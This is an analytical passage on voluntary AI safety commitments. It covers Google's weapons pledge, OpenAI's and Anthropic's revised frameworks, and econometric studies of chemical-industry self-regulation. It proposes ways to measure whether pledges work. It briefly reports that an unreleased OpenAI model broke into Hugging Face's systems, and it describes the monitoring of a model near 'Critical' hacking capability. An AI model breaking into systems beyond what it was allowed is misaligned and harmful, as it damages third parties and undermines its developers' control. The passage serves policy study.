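An early example is Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Google made the promise after employees protested against a military project. In 2021 it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, which Wildeford sees as a turn back towards national security work. It formally removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The removal suggests that the promise went beyond what commercial motives would sustain in 2025, though it may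 have been good business in 2018, when Google risked losing staff.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The full text, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announces the change. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it.

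The clause makes it harder to decide how much credit the pledge deserves. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly reduce its own safeguards and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk limits such cuts, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. An assessor should therefore give the pledge two ratings, one for when rivals are careful and a lower one for when they aren't.

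If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before, and even a company that cared only about the public might then spend the money on something more useful. The clause is therefore not necessarily an admission that commercial motives wouldn't sustain the safeguards.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. Fortune (2025) described this as turning mandatory tests for disinformation into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through rules on how people use its products. An assessor could check whether OpenAI kept running the old tests.

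OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, appeared close to the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, with the largest planned run of that kind still on hold. Monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

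A company that had just let a model break into another firm had strong commercial reasons to do much of this. The break-in explains less about why OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which it did after judging on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. That step followed the framework's threshold, so it is better evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did.

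Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was also supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards. It kept many Astra workloads paused but let others continue under stricter controls. That honours the promise only if those controls count as adequate, which OpenAI decides.

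By then OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices as still in progress. Rewriting a rule just as it begins to constrain a company can strengthen or weaken it. Readers can tell which by comparing the new text with a saved copy of the old one.

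### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic retreated more clearly in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had tied safeguards to levels of danger since 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February revision the policy's most significant update yet. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

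Anthropic explicitly cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of regulation. This suggests that an unconditional pause would have gone well beyond what commercial motives would produce. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals raced on, had "not yet arisen". It dropped the promise before having to keep it, so there is no later conduct to check the promise against.

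Anthropic (2026) offered other explanations when it announced the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have appeared. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the protections planned for later levels may be impossible without their help. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the next levels so that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. That is a fair point, because keeping the promise that way would have looked better in a compliance survey without making the models any safer.

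Not everyone accepts these reasons. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whose cost it described as reasonable, and it promises to maintain or improve them. It dropped the promise that might have been ruinous. The investment test would predict both choices. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, though it has an obvious interest in saying that its own policy worked.

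The policy's change log contains a better example of a lapsed pledge. In October 2024 Anthropic removed a commitment to protect models at its lower security level against distillation. By June 2026 it was blocking distillation on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic probably had its own reasons for building a defence it had stopped promising, which supports the earlier conclusion that such defences belong in the commercial baseline.

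In May 2025, the month it first activated its higher security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but the exclusion also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

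In place of the old pause, Anthropic made promises that depend on its rivals:

- If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

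These promises apply mostly where restraint loses the least business. They could still exceed what commercial motives would produce, because a purely commercial firm with a clear lead might not wait. But the promise to match careful rivals lapses if even one relevant competitor is careless, and Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold. The retreat also predicted later conduct poorly, since nine months afterward Anthropic delayed a training run even though no rival had agreed to do the same.

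### Programmes with a comparison group

Cases like these can't show what a company would have done without its pledge, but researchers who studied older voluntary programmes had enough firms to compare members with non-members.

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its codes resemble AI safety frameworks. They listed more than 100 management practices but no required level of emissions, and each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. When King and Lenox wrote about the program, the trade association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

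King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. A federal law made plants report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, estimated what a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

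Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made members improve faster. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Because members had still improved, an assessor who only compared them before and after joining would have called the programme a success.

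Firms did not join at random, which could bias the comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership increased pollution. In several versions of the calculation in an earlier draft, the increase in air pollution was 7–9% relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 6% a year.

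The same programme seems to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Accident prevention may have been profitable but rare, and the programme may have taught members how to do it. If so, an AI pledge could also improve ordinary reliability while doing little to prevent harm to people outside the company.

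The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows how a badly chosen baseline can make a pledge look more effective than it was. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Industry reached the 50% target a year early. But the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so some of them came before anyone had joined, and the law already required two of the chemicals to be phased out because they damage the ozone layer. Khanna and Damon (1999) compared chemical firms and credited the programme with a significant reduction. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that participants in several major industries had not cut their toxicity-weighted emissions more than other plants had.

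The Climate Challenge programme asked American electricity companies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily from 1995. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) found that early joiners cut their emissions more than late joiners, whose participation was largely symbolic. An average over all members would have hidden this difference. Nobody has made the same comparison between early and late signatories of the 2023 White House commitments.

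### What an AI study would need

Nobody has done an equivalent study of AI pledges, and the main obstacle is the shortage of firms. If a pledge raised the share of firms that use outside testers from 50% to 80%, a simple comparison would need nearly 40 signatories and 40 non-signatories to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bengio and colleagues count only 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

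Researchers could learn more from a small group of firms by following each one over many model releases. Suppose signatories went from 20 to 45 expert-days of outside testing per model after a pledge, while non-signatories went from 10 to 25. The signatories' increase was 10 days larger, which is the estimated effect of the pledge. This estimate holds only if both groups would have increased by the same amount without the pledge, which the researchers could check with several years of figures from before it. Ten releases from one firm are less informative than one release from each of ten firms, because the same managers decide on all of them.

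Evaluators could also compare measures within a firm. If a company promised more red-teaming but said nothing about security, and both grew by the same proportion, a bigger safety budget is a more likely cause than the pledge. This comparison would miss any effect on firms that never signed. Responsible Care's codes called for members to check and train their suppliers and customers, which may have led some non-members to improve. An AI pledge could spread through contracts in the same way.

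All of this requires figures that signatories and non-signatories report in the same form, starting before the pledge. Chemical plants, for example, had to report their emissions from 1987, two years before Responsible Care began. But the risk summaries that California requires don't have to include how many days were spent on testing or how many employees can copy the model's weights. Adding a few such numbers would give researchers a baseline for the next pledge.

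Outside checks might make a difference too. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at 1,460 member and non-member facilities before and after the change. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. This would allow a similar comparison, provided researchers start recording what those developers and their unaudited rivals do in 2027.
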